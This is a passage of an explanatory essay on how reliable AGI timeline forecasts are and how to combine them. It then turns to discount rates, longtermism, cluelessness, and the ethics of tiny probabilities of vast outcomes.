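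The earlier years look worse. Lifland's median moved earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, by 29 years in total. A run like this can happen by chance, but we would also expect one from a forecaster who reacts too little to each surprise. Lifland has said that in 2021 he discounted forecasts of early arrival because he thought people drawn to AI safety were biased towards them. The two men saw the same evidence and worked together, so their records amount to little more than one independent test.

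Uncertainty should shrink on average as evidence comes in. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project agreed but noted that its uncertainty could easily grow in a particular year. If progress is slower than expected, the likely dates move later and spread over more years.

### Accuracy over decades

Most scored forecasts cover no more than a few years, while many AGI forecasts cover decades. One of the few long records comes from Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified superforecasters. In a 2023 paper, he and his colleagues scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change over the next 5, 10 and 25 years.

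Specialists made more accurate forecasts than well-informed generalists about nuclear weapons but not about borders, where accuracy also fell faster with time. So some long-range forecasts contain knowledge. But the researchers deliberately chose topics where change is slow and rare, which gave forecasters a better chance than they would have with a fast-moving technology.

Muehlhauser looked for a broader record in his 2019 review *How Feasible Is Long-Range Forecasting?* and found that past exercises show little about how accurate careful forecasts over ten years or more can be. The forecasts were often too vague to judge and rarely included probabilities. There was also usually no simple rule to compare them with, so even a correct forecast might have been easy to make.

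There is reason to expect AGI forecasts to be poor. Research summarised by Armstrong and Sotala finds that experts judge best when tasks repeat and they soon learn whether they were right. AGI will arrive once, and someone who forecasts it for 2060 may wait decades for feedback. Short-range questions are meant to fill this gap, but it isn't clear that they can. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the settled questions and their views about catastrophic risks by 2100.

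A good recent record is therefore a much stronger reason to trust someone's forecasts for 2028 than their forecasts for 2060. The tournament will provide a useful intermediate test in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### Combining the methods

No method has a good enough record to justify ignoring the others, so a forecaster can average their probabilities, weighting each by how trustworthy it seems. Suppose one model gives a 60% chance of AGI by 2030 and another gives 10%. Equal weights give 35%. A forecaster who gives the second model 80% of the weight gets 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10% = 20%, which is twice that model's own estimate.

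The table extends this example to later dates, with invented figures for the two models.

| AGI by the end of | Fast model | Slow model | Equal weights | 80% weight on the slow model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 60% | 10% | 35% | 20% |
| 2035 | 80% | 20% | 50% | 32% |
| 2040 | 90% | 30% | 60% | 42% |
| 2050 | 95% | 50% | 73% | 59% |
| 2075 | 98% | 80% | 89% | 84% |

Weighting the two models equally gives about a one-in-three chance that AGI arrives by 2030 and more than a one-in-four chance that it arrives after 2050. A plan based on this forecast has to allow for both. Averaging the models' dates would hide this spread. The fast model's median is around 2029 and the slow model's is 2050, so the average is about 2040. The equal-weight mixture gives a 60% chance that AGI arrives by then.

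The weights should change as events fit one model better than the other. The fast model gives a 40% chance that 2030 will end without AGI, and the slow model gives 90%. If 2030 does end without AGI, equal weights would become 31% for the fast model and 69% for the slow one, which is good reason to trust the fast model less but not to discard it.

Averaging works best when forecasters interpret the same evidence differently, but it can be too cautious when they have different evidence. Suppose two people both start at 10%, and each then finds a separate piece of evidence that is nine times as likely if AGI is coming soon. Each now says 50%, so their average is also 50%, but someone who knew both pieces of evidence would say 90%. In AI forecasting, most people use the same few sources, especially METR's, so a plain average is usually the safer choice.

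A forecaster should also give some weight to the possibility that every model is wrong. The AI Futures Project does this by adjusting the output of its weighted mixture. In August 2026, the model gave Halstead a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this was overconfident and used 60% and 80%. Giving one-fifth of the weight to an unknown slower model, with a 20% chance by 2030 and 40% by 2035, produces about the same probabilities. Lifland made a similar adjustment to the group's 2025 model, moving his median for the superhuman coder from the end of 2028 to 2030, and now thinks 2030 looks more accurate.

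The same arithmetic applies to the gap between the modellers and the expert panel. The modellers' November forecasts centre on about a 50% chance that AI will beat top experts before 2028. A reader who gives these forecasts only 20% of the weight gets a chance of about 10%, even if every other forecast is zero. That figure should be somewhat lower, because the modellers assume that nobody slows development.

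### Why detailed scenarios feel more likely than they are

Scenarios are harder to combine with other forecasts because their detail affects how believable they seem. Adding a detail to a story can never make it more probable, since the shorter story happens whenever the longer one does. People often judge the more detailed story to be more probable anyway, an error the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called the conjunction fallacy.

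In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested professional forecasters at a conference. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then suspend relations. The second event is only one way for the first to happen, yet the second group's typical estimate was 0.47%, compared with 0.14% for the first group. The invasion supplied a cause, which made the suspension easier to imagine.

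A long scenario can be unlikely even when each step is likely. If each of ten steps is 90% likely given the ones before, the whole sequence has a 35% chance. At 80% per step, it has an 11% chance. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland recalls that the team gave perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals its fictional AIs end up with, because it had to choose something specific and every specific choice was unlikely. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that the writers kept 2027 as the date, still Kokotajlo's most likely year, partly because changing it would have been annoying.

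AGI can arrive in many ways, so the chance of it arriving by a given date is higher than the chance of any one scenario in which it does. A mistaken detail in a scenario is therefore weak evidence against its date. *AI 2027* has the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects in mid-2026, but the AI Futures Project reported in a review that it had seen no sign of this by August. It also found that AI progress had reached most of the pace predicted in the scenario.

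## Deciding how much a distant outcome counts

A forecaster can estimate how likely transformative AI is by a given year, but anyone deciding what to do about it also has to compare effects that come at different times. Economists do this with a discount rate, the yearly percentage by which they count a future benefit or harm for less than a present one:

present value = future value / (1 + r)^t

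Here r is the discount rate and t is the number of years until the effect. The table gives the present value of a harm that will cost $1 million when it happens.

| Years until the harm | At 1% | At 1.4% | At 3% | At 5.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $951,000 | $933,000 | $863,000 | $765,000 |
| 30 | $742,000 | $659,000 | $412,000 | $201,000 |
| 100 | $370,000 | $249,000 | $52,000 | $4,700 |

Raising the discount rate from 1% to 5.5% lowers the present value of a harm five years away by about a fifth. For a harm a century away, the same increase divides the present value by almost 80.

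### The Ramsey rule

Economists usually choose a rate with a formula named after Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician who worked on the problem in 1928:

discount rate = δ + ηg

- δ is the rate of pure time preference. It reduces the weight of people's wellbeing for no other reason than that it comes later.
- g is the yearly growth in average consumption, or how fast people are getting richer.
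- η measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra dollar does half as much good for someone twice as rich. If η is 2, it does a quarter as much.

Someone who cares equally about every generation can still have a reason to discount future dollars, because of ηg. At 2% growth, people will be twice as rich in 35 years, so a dollar will do less good then than now. If people are getting poorer, g is negative and a future dollar will do more good than one today.

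The best-known dispute about these numbers is between two economists of climate change, Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus:

| | δ | η | g | Discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% |

Stern wanted much faster cuts in emissions than Nordhaus did. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, traces their disagreement almost entirely to the discount rate. At Stern's rate, damage a century away counts about fifty times as much as at Nordhaus's. But pure time preference (δ) accounts for only 1.4 of the 4.1 percentage points between their rates. An economist who set δ at zero and otherwise agreed with Nordhaus would still discount at 4%.

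One way to choose η is to imagine taking money from someone with £50,000 and giving it to someone with £20,000, with some of it lost in the transfer. A person who would accept a loss of up to 60% has an η of 1, and one who would accept up to 80% has an η of about 1.8. Greaves also reports estimates from behaviour, such as 2 to 4 from the insurance people buy and about 2 from British taxes in the 1970s. None of these methods settles the value of η, because the formula uses one number for attitudes to risk, to inequality today and to inequality between generations, and a person could reasonably feel differently about each.

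AI makes g unusually hard to guess. If it raised growth to 10% a year, a dollar ten years from now would do only 39% as much good as a dollar today, even with an η of 1. If it caused a disaster, g could be negative.

Growth is also a weaker reason to discount deaths than to discount money. US agencies put a dollar value on preventing a death, and some raise it as incomes grow, as Shulman and Thornley note in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* If that value grows as fast as incomes, the discount rate for deaths is δ + (η − 1)g, which is 0.1% with Stern's numbers and 3.5% with Nordhaus's.

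### Whether the present should count for more

Ramsey thought δ should be zero, as did the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick. They argued that the date of an experience has no bearing on how good or bad it is. Curing a headache does the same good in any year, provided the person and the pain are the same. Even a low rate of pure time preference sharply reduces the weight given to the distant future. At 1% a year, one death today counts as much as about 145 deaths 500 years from now. At 3%, it counts as much as about 2.6 million.

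The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that the good reasons for discounting distant effects are only correlated with the passage of time. For example, distant effects are usually less certain, and the people affected may be richer. He thought we should account for each reason directly, because they don't all grow stronger at a steady yearly rate.

Greaves describes another argument, from the economist Tyler Cowen. Suppose Sarah could live in this century or the next, and her life would go slightly better in the next, with no effect on anyone else. So living later seems better, but with a positive δ, the later life can count as worse.

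Pure time preference can also lead people to make choices they know they will regret. In Greaves's example, Ben discounts his future pleasures but not his past ones. On Monday he chooses one doughnut on Tuesday over two on Wednesday, knowing that by Wednesday he will wish he had chosen two. He could avoid the regret by discounting from a fixed date, but then deaths in the past would count as worse than deaths now.

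The most common defence of pure time preference is that people have special obligations to those close to them. Parents may put their own children first, so a generation may perhaps put itself and its children first. Beckerman and Hepburn (2007), in *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review*, trace this kind of ethics to David Hume and think it probably matches public attitudes around the world. Cowen and Parfit's objection to the defence is that a parent may favour their own child without believing that other children's pain matters less.

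Special obligations also don't justify a constant discount rate. Closeness to one's children and grandchildren is a reason to give the next few generations extra weight, but not to prefer the people of 2326 to those of 2426. Weitzman (1998) observes in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* that people hardly care whether an event is three centuries away or four, yet a constant 3% rate makes the later event count for only a twentieth as much.

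Another objection is that treating all generations equally would require too much sacrifice from the present one. Invested money grows, so a dollar saved now can provide several dollars later. The economist Kenneth Arrow calculated that, on plausible assumptions, a δ of zero would require people to save more than two-thirds of their income. They would be saving for descendants who would probably be richer than they are anyway, which makes the sacrifice harder to accept than one the rich make for the poor.

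Arrow's figure depends on his other assumptions, and a higher η or faster technical progress lowers it. The objection also seems to be about how much anyone has to sacrifice, which a society could limit directly without treating later suffering as less bad.

Other economists argue from democracy that people prefer benefits sooner and a government should respect what its citizens want. This is a better argument about who has the authority to decide than about what matters, because future people have no vote. Someone's impatience for their own holiday is also poor evidence of how they would weigh a stranger's life in 2126. Britain's standard discount rate includes 0.5% for pure time preference, but according to UK government guidance, Stern's review found this indefensible where a project makes large and irreversible transfers of wealth from the future to the present.

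Market returns are a reason to discount whatever the value of δ. If a government can earn 5% elsewhere, a project that returns 2% is a poor way to help people in the future, though it may still be better than spending the money today. This reasoning works when the investment can compensate the people who would have gained from the project, so it fails for extinction, which would leave nobody to receive the money.

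### The chance that nobody is there to benefit

A future benefit is also worth less if there may be nobody to enjoy it. Stern's δ of 0.1% a year allows for this risk, not for any preference for the present. If humanity has a 0.1% chance of ending each year, a benefit a century away has about a 90% chance of reaching anyone.

Oxera's *A formula for success* (2020), an economic consultancy's review of the British rate, sets out a formula with a separate term, L, for this kind of risk:

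discount rate = δ + L + μg

Here μ is the same as η. With 0.5% for δ, 1% for L, a μ of 1 and 2% growth, the rate is 3.5%. L is meant to cover any event that would wipe out a project's benefits, such as a major war. If it covered only extinction, 1% a year would mean a 63% chance of extinction within a century, far above most estimates.

Keeping L separate matters because people can change the risk of a catastrophe. A government planning a flood barrier can treat humanity's chance of survival as fixed. But AI safety funding is meant to improve that chance, so a government deciding whether to provide it has to estimate the chance of survival with and without the funding.

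Extinction risk may also be concentrated in a short period. Suppose AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone in the next decade, and the risk afterwards is negligible. People then have the same 90% chance of being around at every later date, so extinction risk is no more reason to discount the year 2500 than 2050. If the 10% risk recurred every decade instead, the chance of anyone being alive in 500 years would be about 0.5%.

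### Uncertainty about the rate

Nobody knows the right discount rate for the next century. Weitzman showed that averaging the candidate rates gives too little weight to the distant future.

Suppose the true discount rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7%, and will stay there. A benefit of $1,000 in 100 years is worth $370 now at 1% and $1.15 at 7%. The average of the two values is about $185, which is what a constant rate of 1.7% would give. Discounting at the average rate of 4% would give only about $20.

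The effective rate falls as the date gets further away:

| Years ahead | Share of value left at 1% | Share left at 7% | Average | Single rate that gives the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 71% | 83% | 3.7% |
| 50 | 61% | 3% | 32% | 2.3% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.1% | 19% | 1.7% |
| 200 | 14% | Almost none | 7% | 1.4% |

Discounted at 7%, a benefit in 200 years is worth so little that nearly all of the average comes from the 1% case. For very distant dates, the effective rate approaches the lowest rate the forecaster considers possible. This result holds only if rates persist. If they jumped between 1% and 7% at random each year, the high and low years would offset each other and the effective rate would stay near the middle.

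The economist Christian Gollier found that the same method gives the opposite answer, an effective rate that rises with distance, when applied to an investment's final value. After a century, $1 grows to $2.70 at 1% and to $868 at 7%. The average is $435, which corresponds to 6.3% a year.

Freeman (2010) tried to settle the puzzle by asking which rule makes people better off on average. He proved that Gollier's rule can reject worthwhile projects and that Weitzman's rule is correct within the economy Weitzman described. Greaves cautions that neither rule is right in general, because the answer depends on how rich people turn out to be in each case. Governments have nonetheless adopted declining rates. The British rate is 3.5% for the first thirty years and then starts to fall, on a schedule that Oxera described in 2002.

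### The argument for strong longtermism

If δ is zero, the size of the future becomes important. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, point out that recorded history goes back 5,000 years, while a typical mammal species would have more than 200,000 years left at humanity's age. The Earth could remain habitable for a billion. In outline, their argument is:

1. The expected number of people in the far future is enormous compared with the number alive now.
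2. A person's wellbeing matters equally whenever that person lives.
3. People today can do things that predictably improve the far future, and some of these do more expected good than anything they could do for the near future alone.
4. Therefore, in the most important decisions people face today, the best options are those with the best effects on the far future.

This conclusion is about which options are best. Greaves and MacAskill also argue that people ought to choose such options, because so much is at stake and the personal sacrifice is usually modest by comparison. In their 2023 *Summary*, both claims apply even if "the far future" doesn't start until a century from now.

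A rough calculation shows how much the value of the future depends on giving all generations equal weight. Suppose ten billion people are alive at any time and each lives for 80 years, so that 125 million are born every year. Over 200,000 years, 25 trillion people would be born. The table shows how many lives the same future is worth if a life counts for slightly less with each year further into the future.

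| Yearly reduction | Equivalent number of lives |
|---|---|
| None | 25 trillion |
| 0.1% | 125 billion |
| 1% | 12.5 billion |
| 3% | 4.2 billion |

Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million is worth 25 million lives if future lives are not discounted, but only 12,500 if they are discounted by 1% a year. At that rate, the whole future counts for little more than the people already alive. Strong longtermism therefore depends on a rate of pure time preference very close to zero. It also depends on the risk of extinction eventually falling, because a permanent 0.1% yearly chance of extinction would also reduce the expected number of future lives to 125 billion.

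Many people would reject the argument even if they accepted a δ of zero. On this calculation, most of the value of preventing extinction comes from allowing people to exist who otherwise wouldn't. Someone who thinks that a person who never exists has lost nothing would see no loss in those missing trillions. Shulman and Thornley note that longtermists themselves disagree about this, and that some care more about preventing future suffering than about adding happy lives. Other critics doubt that anyone can predictably affect the far future, which the third premise requires.

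### When the outcome may be five years away

Most of these disputes matter little if AI transforms society soon. At a 3% discount rate, a harm five years away counts 86% as much as the same harm today. At 7%, the highest rate Shulman and Thornley found in US guidance, it counts 71% as much. Forecasters' estimates of how likely such a harm is differ by far more than these two figures do.

Suppose AGI brings a harm whenever it arrives. At a 3% discount rate, the harm keeps 84% of its full weight under the fast model from the earlier averaging example and 46% under the slow one. This calculation places arrivals in the middle of each period and leaves out those after 2075. The fast model makes AGI by 2030 six times as likely, but it less than doubles the weight of the harm. Someone who trusts the slow model therefore still has substantial reason to care, though they may reasonably choose a different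 time to act.

People alive today would also be among the victims, so the case for attention doesn't have to mention future generations. Shulman and Thornley make this case with the cost-benefit analysis that US agencies already use for road safety and pollution. They consider a ten-year programme against AI disasters, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, and count as a catastrophe any event that kills at least five billion people. Their calculation has six steps:

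- The programme costs less than $400 billion, including up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance.
- It lowers the chance of a catastrophe in the decade by 0.1 percentage points.
- A catastrophe would kill at least five in every nine people, so the programme saves about 181,500 American lives on average.
- At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, this is worth $1.27 trillion.
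- Discounting for ten years at 7% reduces it to $646 billion.
- About 80% of the years of life saved, or $517 billion, go to Americans alive in 2025.

The programme passes the test even if only people alive in the United States today count. Most of the assumptions are deliberately harsh. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic. With that reduction, a 3% discount rate and the department's main figure of $11.8 million per life, the benefits are more than twenty times the cost.

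The estimated reduction in risk is the weak point, because it is a judgement with no data behind it. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a large number of worlds like ours and suggesting that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. On their harshest assumptions, the programme breaks even at a reduction of 0.062 percentage points, which leaves little room for error. The AI portion has much more room, since at $10 billion it would pay for itself if it prevented a catastrophe in one world in 65,000.

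Earlier arrival dates strengthen this argument. Shulman and Thornley used Ord's estimate of a 10% risk from AI over a century, which combines a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 with a 20% chance of existential catastrophe if it came. They spread the risk evenly, at about 1% per decade. If AGI instead has an even chance of arriving by 2035, as in the equal-weight average of the two models, Ord's 20% implies a risk of about 10% from AI that arrives within nine years. For people now alive, that is roughly ten times the risk Shulman and Thornley assigned to a decade, with no change in anyone's moral views. But the 20% is a guess, and some existential catastrophes, such as permanent loss of control to AI, might leave most people alive.

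Shulman and Thornley also think governments should prefer this argument to the longtermist one, which they say "overshoots". If losing the future would be an overwhelming loss, a government should accept extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. It might cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies whose residents train to rebuild civilisation. Voters would reject such a policy. Policies based on cost-benefit analysis rarely require people to pay much more than the protection is worth to them. Shulman and Thornley expect these policies to reduce existential risk almost as much, because governments currently spend so little that many cheap measures remain.

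The two approaches differ most over measures that do little for people now alive. The main example is refuges that would help survivors of a catastrophe rebuild, which Shulman and Thornley would fund only as far as present citizens are willing to pay for the sake of later generations. The interests of present people can also favour faster development, since some of them might miss out on a cure if AI is delayed. And if transformative AI is a century away, almost nobody now alive will live to see it, so the case for preparing has to depend on concern for people not yet born.

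## Judging whether present action can affect the far future

Concern for people not yet born is a reason to act only if we can foresee that something done now would improve their lives. Many critics of strong longtermism accept that future people matter as much as people alive today, but doubt that anyone can tell which acts would help them, or that the help would last.

### Cluelessness

The philosopher James Lenman raised the first doubt in 2000. He aimed it at consequentialism, the view that only an act's consequences make it right or wrong. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, a critical reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, reconstructs his argument roughly as follows:

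1. We have no idea what the long-term effects of any of our acts will be.
2. So we have no idea which acts consequentialism gives us reason to choose.
3. An adequate ethical theory has to guide us, so consequentialism is not adequate.

Greaves (2016) points out in *Cluelessness* that the problem is wider than this, because consequences matter at least somewhat on any plausible moral theory. In her example, someone stops to help an old lady across the road. This slightly changes the timing of both their journeys home, so they delay or hurry other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds will almost certainly change which child it is. That child will do different things over a lifetime and affect which other people come to exist. These effects keep spreading and soon matter far more than the help crossing the road.

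The actual effects are very unlikely to cancel out. If each one is equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, the total after n effects is typically about √n units from zero. A million such effects would leave the world roughly a thousand units better or worse.

The unforeseeable effects of helping an old lady across the road cancel in expectation. Helping her might lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but so might walking past her, and nobody has any reason to think one more likely than the other. Helping therefore has the higher expected value, because she crosses safely. Greaves calls this kind of uncertainty simple cluelessness and considers it harmless.

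Lenman rejects this reply because it relies on the principle of indifference, the rule that we should treat possibilities as equally likely when no evidence favours any of them. The principle can give contradictory answers. If we know only that someone will take a book from a shelf, the chance that it is red seems to be a half if the options are "red" and "not red", but a tenth if they are ten colours. Greaves accepts that the principle fails in its general form, but argues that anyone who gave up all such reasoning could no longer learn from medical trials, since interpreting the results requires some neutral starting point. Mason (2004), in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference*, likewise argues that practical reasoning can't do without the principle. It seems safe to use in the dictator case, where the two stories are exact mirror images.

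Other cases are not symmetrical. Charities that hand out bednets against malaria save children's lives, which also changes the size of the population. If the world has too many people, the indirect harm might outweigh the good done to the children, but if it has too few, the indirect benefits might be even larger than that good. Foreign money for health care might also weaken the pressure on governments to provide it themselves. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness, where there are reasons to expect both good and bad long-run effects and no clear way to weigh them. Being unsure which side is right doesn't justify giving each a probability of exactly 50%.

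Work on AI could also have opposing effects. Research that makes AI more reliable might prevent a disaster, but it might also make AI easier to sell and so bring more powerful systems sooner. Delaying development gives safety researchers more time but might let a less careful developer take the lead.

One reply is to rely on effects that are consistent across many cases. In *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014), Burch-Brown argues on statistical grounds that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, so we have good reason to follow them even though any single act might turn out badly. This argument is convincing for actions such as keeping people healthy, which people have done many times in many places, but it helps less with transformative AI, which nobody has introduced before.

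Greaves explores another approach, in which a person uses a set of reasonable probability assignments instead of choosing one. Suppose a grant would save 100 lives directly, and its indirect effects are worth anything from −300 to +500 lives, depending on the assignment. The total is then between −200 and +600. On the most permissive rule that Greaves considers, an option is acceptable unless another is better on every assignment, so the funder may make the grant or refuse it. On a stricter rule, an option is acceptable only if no other is better on any assignment. Neither choice is then acceptable, so the rule doesn't help the funder decide.

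More information can sometimes settle the choice. If research narrowed the indirect effects to between −50 and +200 lives, the total would be between +50 and +300, and the grant would be better under every set of probabilities. But the funder has to learn enough before deciding, and nobody can run a study of how a grant made today will affect the year 3000.

Greaves ends by doubting her own account. Choosing a job, having children and going to war all involve conflicting reasons that nobody knows how to weigh, yet most people make such choices without feeling paralysed. So perhaps people worry too much about cluelessness when they give to charity, or perhaps she has not found the real source of the worry. Refusing to act does not avoid the problem, because its long-run effects are just as unknown.

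### Effects that fade

Even a clearly good change may not last. Tarsney (2023), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, models someone who tries to put the world into a better state, such as one in which humanity survives. In any later year, an outside event may cancel the difference this made. A war might destroy the civilisation that the person helped to save. Or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might have evolved and taken its place. After either event, it no longer matters what the person did. If such events happen at a constant yearly rate r, then:

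share of the effect left after t years = e^(−rt)

At a rate of 1% a year, 37% of the effect is left after a century and almost none after a thousand years.

| Yearly rate of cancelling events | Left after 100 years | Left after 1,000 years | Left after 10,000 years | Average time the effect lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.005% | Almost none | 100 years |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% | 1,000 years |
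| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 10,000 years |

The arithmetic is the same as for a discount rate, so someone who gives every generation equal weight may still have to discount distant effects heavily. The right rate depends on the kind of change. Extinction is very hard to reverse, but a new law is easier, and if it is a good idea, someone else might have passed it a few years later anyway. Tarsney therefore suggests that efforts to prevent extinction may do more good than efforts to reform institutions or values.

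To see how low the rate has to be, Tarsney compares two ways of spending $1 million. Health programmes in poor countries would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life. The alternative is to reduce the risk of extinction, for which Tarsney deliberately uses pessimistic numbers. If all of humanity worked on nothing else for a thousand years, it would raise its chance of surviving that long by one percentage point. $1 million buys about two trillionths of that work, so it raises the chance by 2 in 100 trillion. Tarsney counts only the benefits that come after the thousand years.

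Suppose humanity stays on Earth and enjoys 6 billion years of healthy life each year. The expected benefit of the $1 million is then:

(2 ÷ 100 trillion) × 6 billion ÷ r = 0.00012 ÷ r

This exceeds 10,000 only if r is below about 0.000000012, or one cancelling event every 83 million years, which is a very optimistic expectation. If humanity spreads to other stars, the population grows with the volume of space it has reached, and one event every 7,400 years is rare enough.

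The result depends as much on the pessimistic estimate of what the money can achieve as on the rate. Tarsney also cites an estimate that $100 billion could reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point, which would mean that $1 million reduces it by one in ten million. The formula then gives 600 ÷ r, and preventing extinction does more good than the health programmes at any rate below 6% a year, even if humanity never leaves Earth. Both estimates of what the money can achieve are guesses, and they differ by a factor of five million.

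Tarsney then allows for uncertainty. Suppose there is only a one-in-a-thousand chance that humanity will settle other stars and, if it does, only a one-in-a-thousand chance that cancelling events happen no more than once in a million years. The chance of both is one in a million, but the resulting future would be so large that preventing extinction does about 47 times as much expected good as the health programmes, even with the pessimistic numbers. The best cases largely determine the average, much as the lowest discount rate largely determines Weitzman's.

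Longtermism therefore survives this objection if we maximise expected value. But on some reasonable views of the world, it survives only because of tiny probabilities of enormous futures, which makes Tarsney uneasy.

### How continuing danger shortens the future

Many people who want to prevent extinction also think the risk is high. Ord, for example, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, argues that a higher risk often makes prevention less valuable, even though the opposite seems natural.

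In the simplest version of the argument, every century of human life has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. Reducing this century's risk by a fraction f, without changing later risks, is then worth f × v, regardless of r.

For example, halving a risk of 20% raises the chance of surviving this century by ten percentage points. At that level of risk, humanity can expect five centuries in all if it survives this one, so the expected gain is half a century. Halving a risk of 2% raises the chance of survival by only one percentage point, but the expected future is fifty centuries, so the expected gain is again half a century. A reduction of one percentage point is therefore worth ten times as much when the risk is 2% as when it is 20%.

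On these assumptions, removing all of this century's risk is worth one century of human life. With 8 billion people alive, that is 800 billion years of life, so cutting the risk by a tenth is worth 80 billion years. But a project that cut the risk by only a trillionth would be worth less than one year of one person's life, and Thorstad points out that lifting several people out of poverty might do more good.

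These values are higher if the future keeps getting better, but they then fall even more steeply as risk rises. If the value of each century grows with the square of its distance from today, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth as much as 495 centuries like the present one at a 2% risk, but only 4.5 at a 20% risk.

The best reply is that the danger may be temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan wrote of a "time of perils", in which a civilisation has gained the power to destroy itself but has not yet learned to control that power. If the danger lasts N centuries and the future after that is worth S, the value of cutting this century's risk becomes:

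f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × S

The first part cannot exceed one century, but the second can be very large because people who survive the danger have a long future ahead. The table assumes a risk of 20% a century during the dangerous period and gives the value, in centuries of human life, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth.

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
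|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 200 | 160 | 27 | 0.1 |

Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend, it makes sense to spend heavily on staying alive. If it lasts all year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

Thorstad doubts that humanity will be in danger for only a short time. People have suggested that humanity will become wiser, that richer societies will spend more on safety, or that colonies in space will protect against a disaster on Earth. Thorstad finds these reasons too weak to support the very large drop in risk that the reply requires. Colonies would help against asteroids, for instance, but Ord puts all natural risks together at only one in 10,000 over the next century. A superintelligent machine that had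 taken over the Earth could probably reach Mars too.

*Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022) limits its criticism to arguments that don't appeal to AI, so it leaves out the important possibility that AI itself might end the danger. This is a large gap for anyone mainly worried about AI. If people keep control of very capable AI and use it to prevent later disasters, the dangerous period might be over within decades, and the first column of the table applies. But AI might instead be the first of many dangerous technologies, in which case the last column is closer to the truth. There is little evidence either way, and the answer can change the value of reducing risk by a factor of two thousand.

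### Tiny chances of vast value

"Pascal's Mugging" (Bostrom, 2009) describes a problem with acting on tiny chances of enormous rewards. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic to repay him with an enormous reward. Suppose Pascal thinks there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that this is true. If the mugger offers 100 trillion extra days of happy life, the expected gain is 100 days, which is worth more than a wallet. Pascal may find larger promises less believable, but unless the probability he assigns them falls at least as fast as the reward grows, the mugger can always name a reward large enough to outweigh the loss of the wallet.

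Philosophers call the general view fanaticism. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) defines it as the view that any certain good, however large, is worse than a chance, however tiny, of some sufficiently enormous good. *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) also applies the idea to disasters, so that a tiny chance of an extreme enough disaster is worse than any ordinary bad outcome.

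In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) use a story to show that fanaticism, though easy to dislike, is hard to avoid. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%, which seems an excellent trade. He then offers a hundred years with a probability about 0.1% lower, and so on. After 50,000 trades, the ticket promises 10^50,000 years but has less than a one in 10²¹ chance of working, and the person dies that night.

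The series of trades looks terrible as a whole, even though each trade looks good. Beckstead and Thomas prove that there are only three ways to respond, each with a drawback.

The first is to accept the final ticket, and therefore fanaticism. Someone who does this would let a person die of malaria to fund research with almost no chance of success, if success would create enough happy lives. Beckstead and Thomas argue that such a person would also prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite good.

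Wilkinson accepts fanaticism and distrusts the intuition against it, because people judge small probabilities badly. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a one-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a one-in-a-million chance. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. Wilkinson's point is fair, but it also weakens the case for fanaticism, because the devil's argument relies on our intuition that every trade is good, even at odds of one in a billion billion.

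The second is to refuse one of the trades, which Beckstead and Thomas call timidity. The philosopher Bradley Monton proposes one version, which is to ignore any probability below some threshold. But whether an outcome falls below the threshold depends on how finely we describe it. For example, a 50% chance of ten happy years is well above any sensible threshold, but those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each extremely unlikely. Someone who ignored them all would see no value in the offer.

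Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ignoring only the very best and very worst outcomes, up to a fixed total probability. Even then, if the chance of a reward falls from just above the threshold to just below it, no increase in the reward can make up for that drop.

Another timid view is that value has a ceiling, so that each extra million years adds less than the last. On this view, an act does less good the closer the universe already is to the ceiling. Beckstead and Thomas object that ending extreme poverty could then be almost worthless if many good things had happened in distant galaxies long ago. Wilkinson makes a similar objection using events in ancient Egypt.

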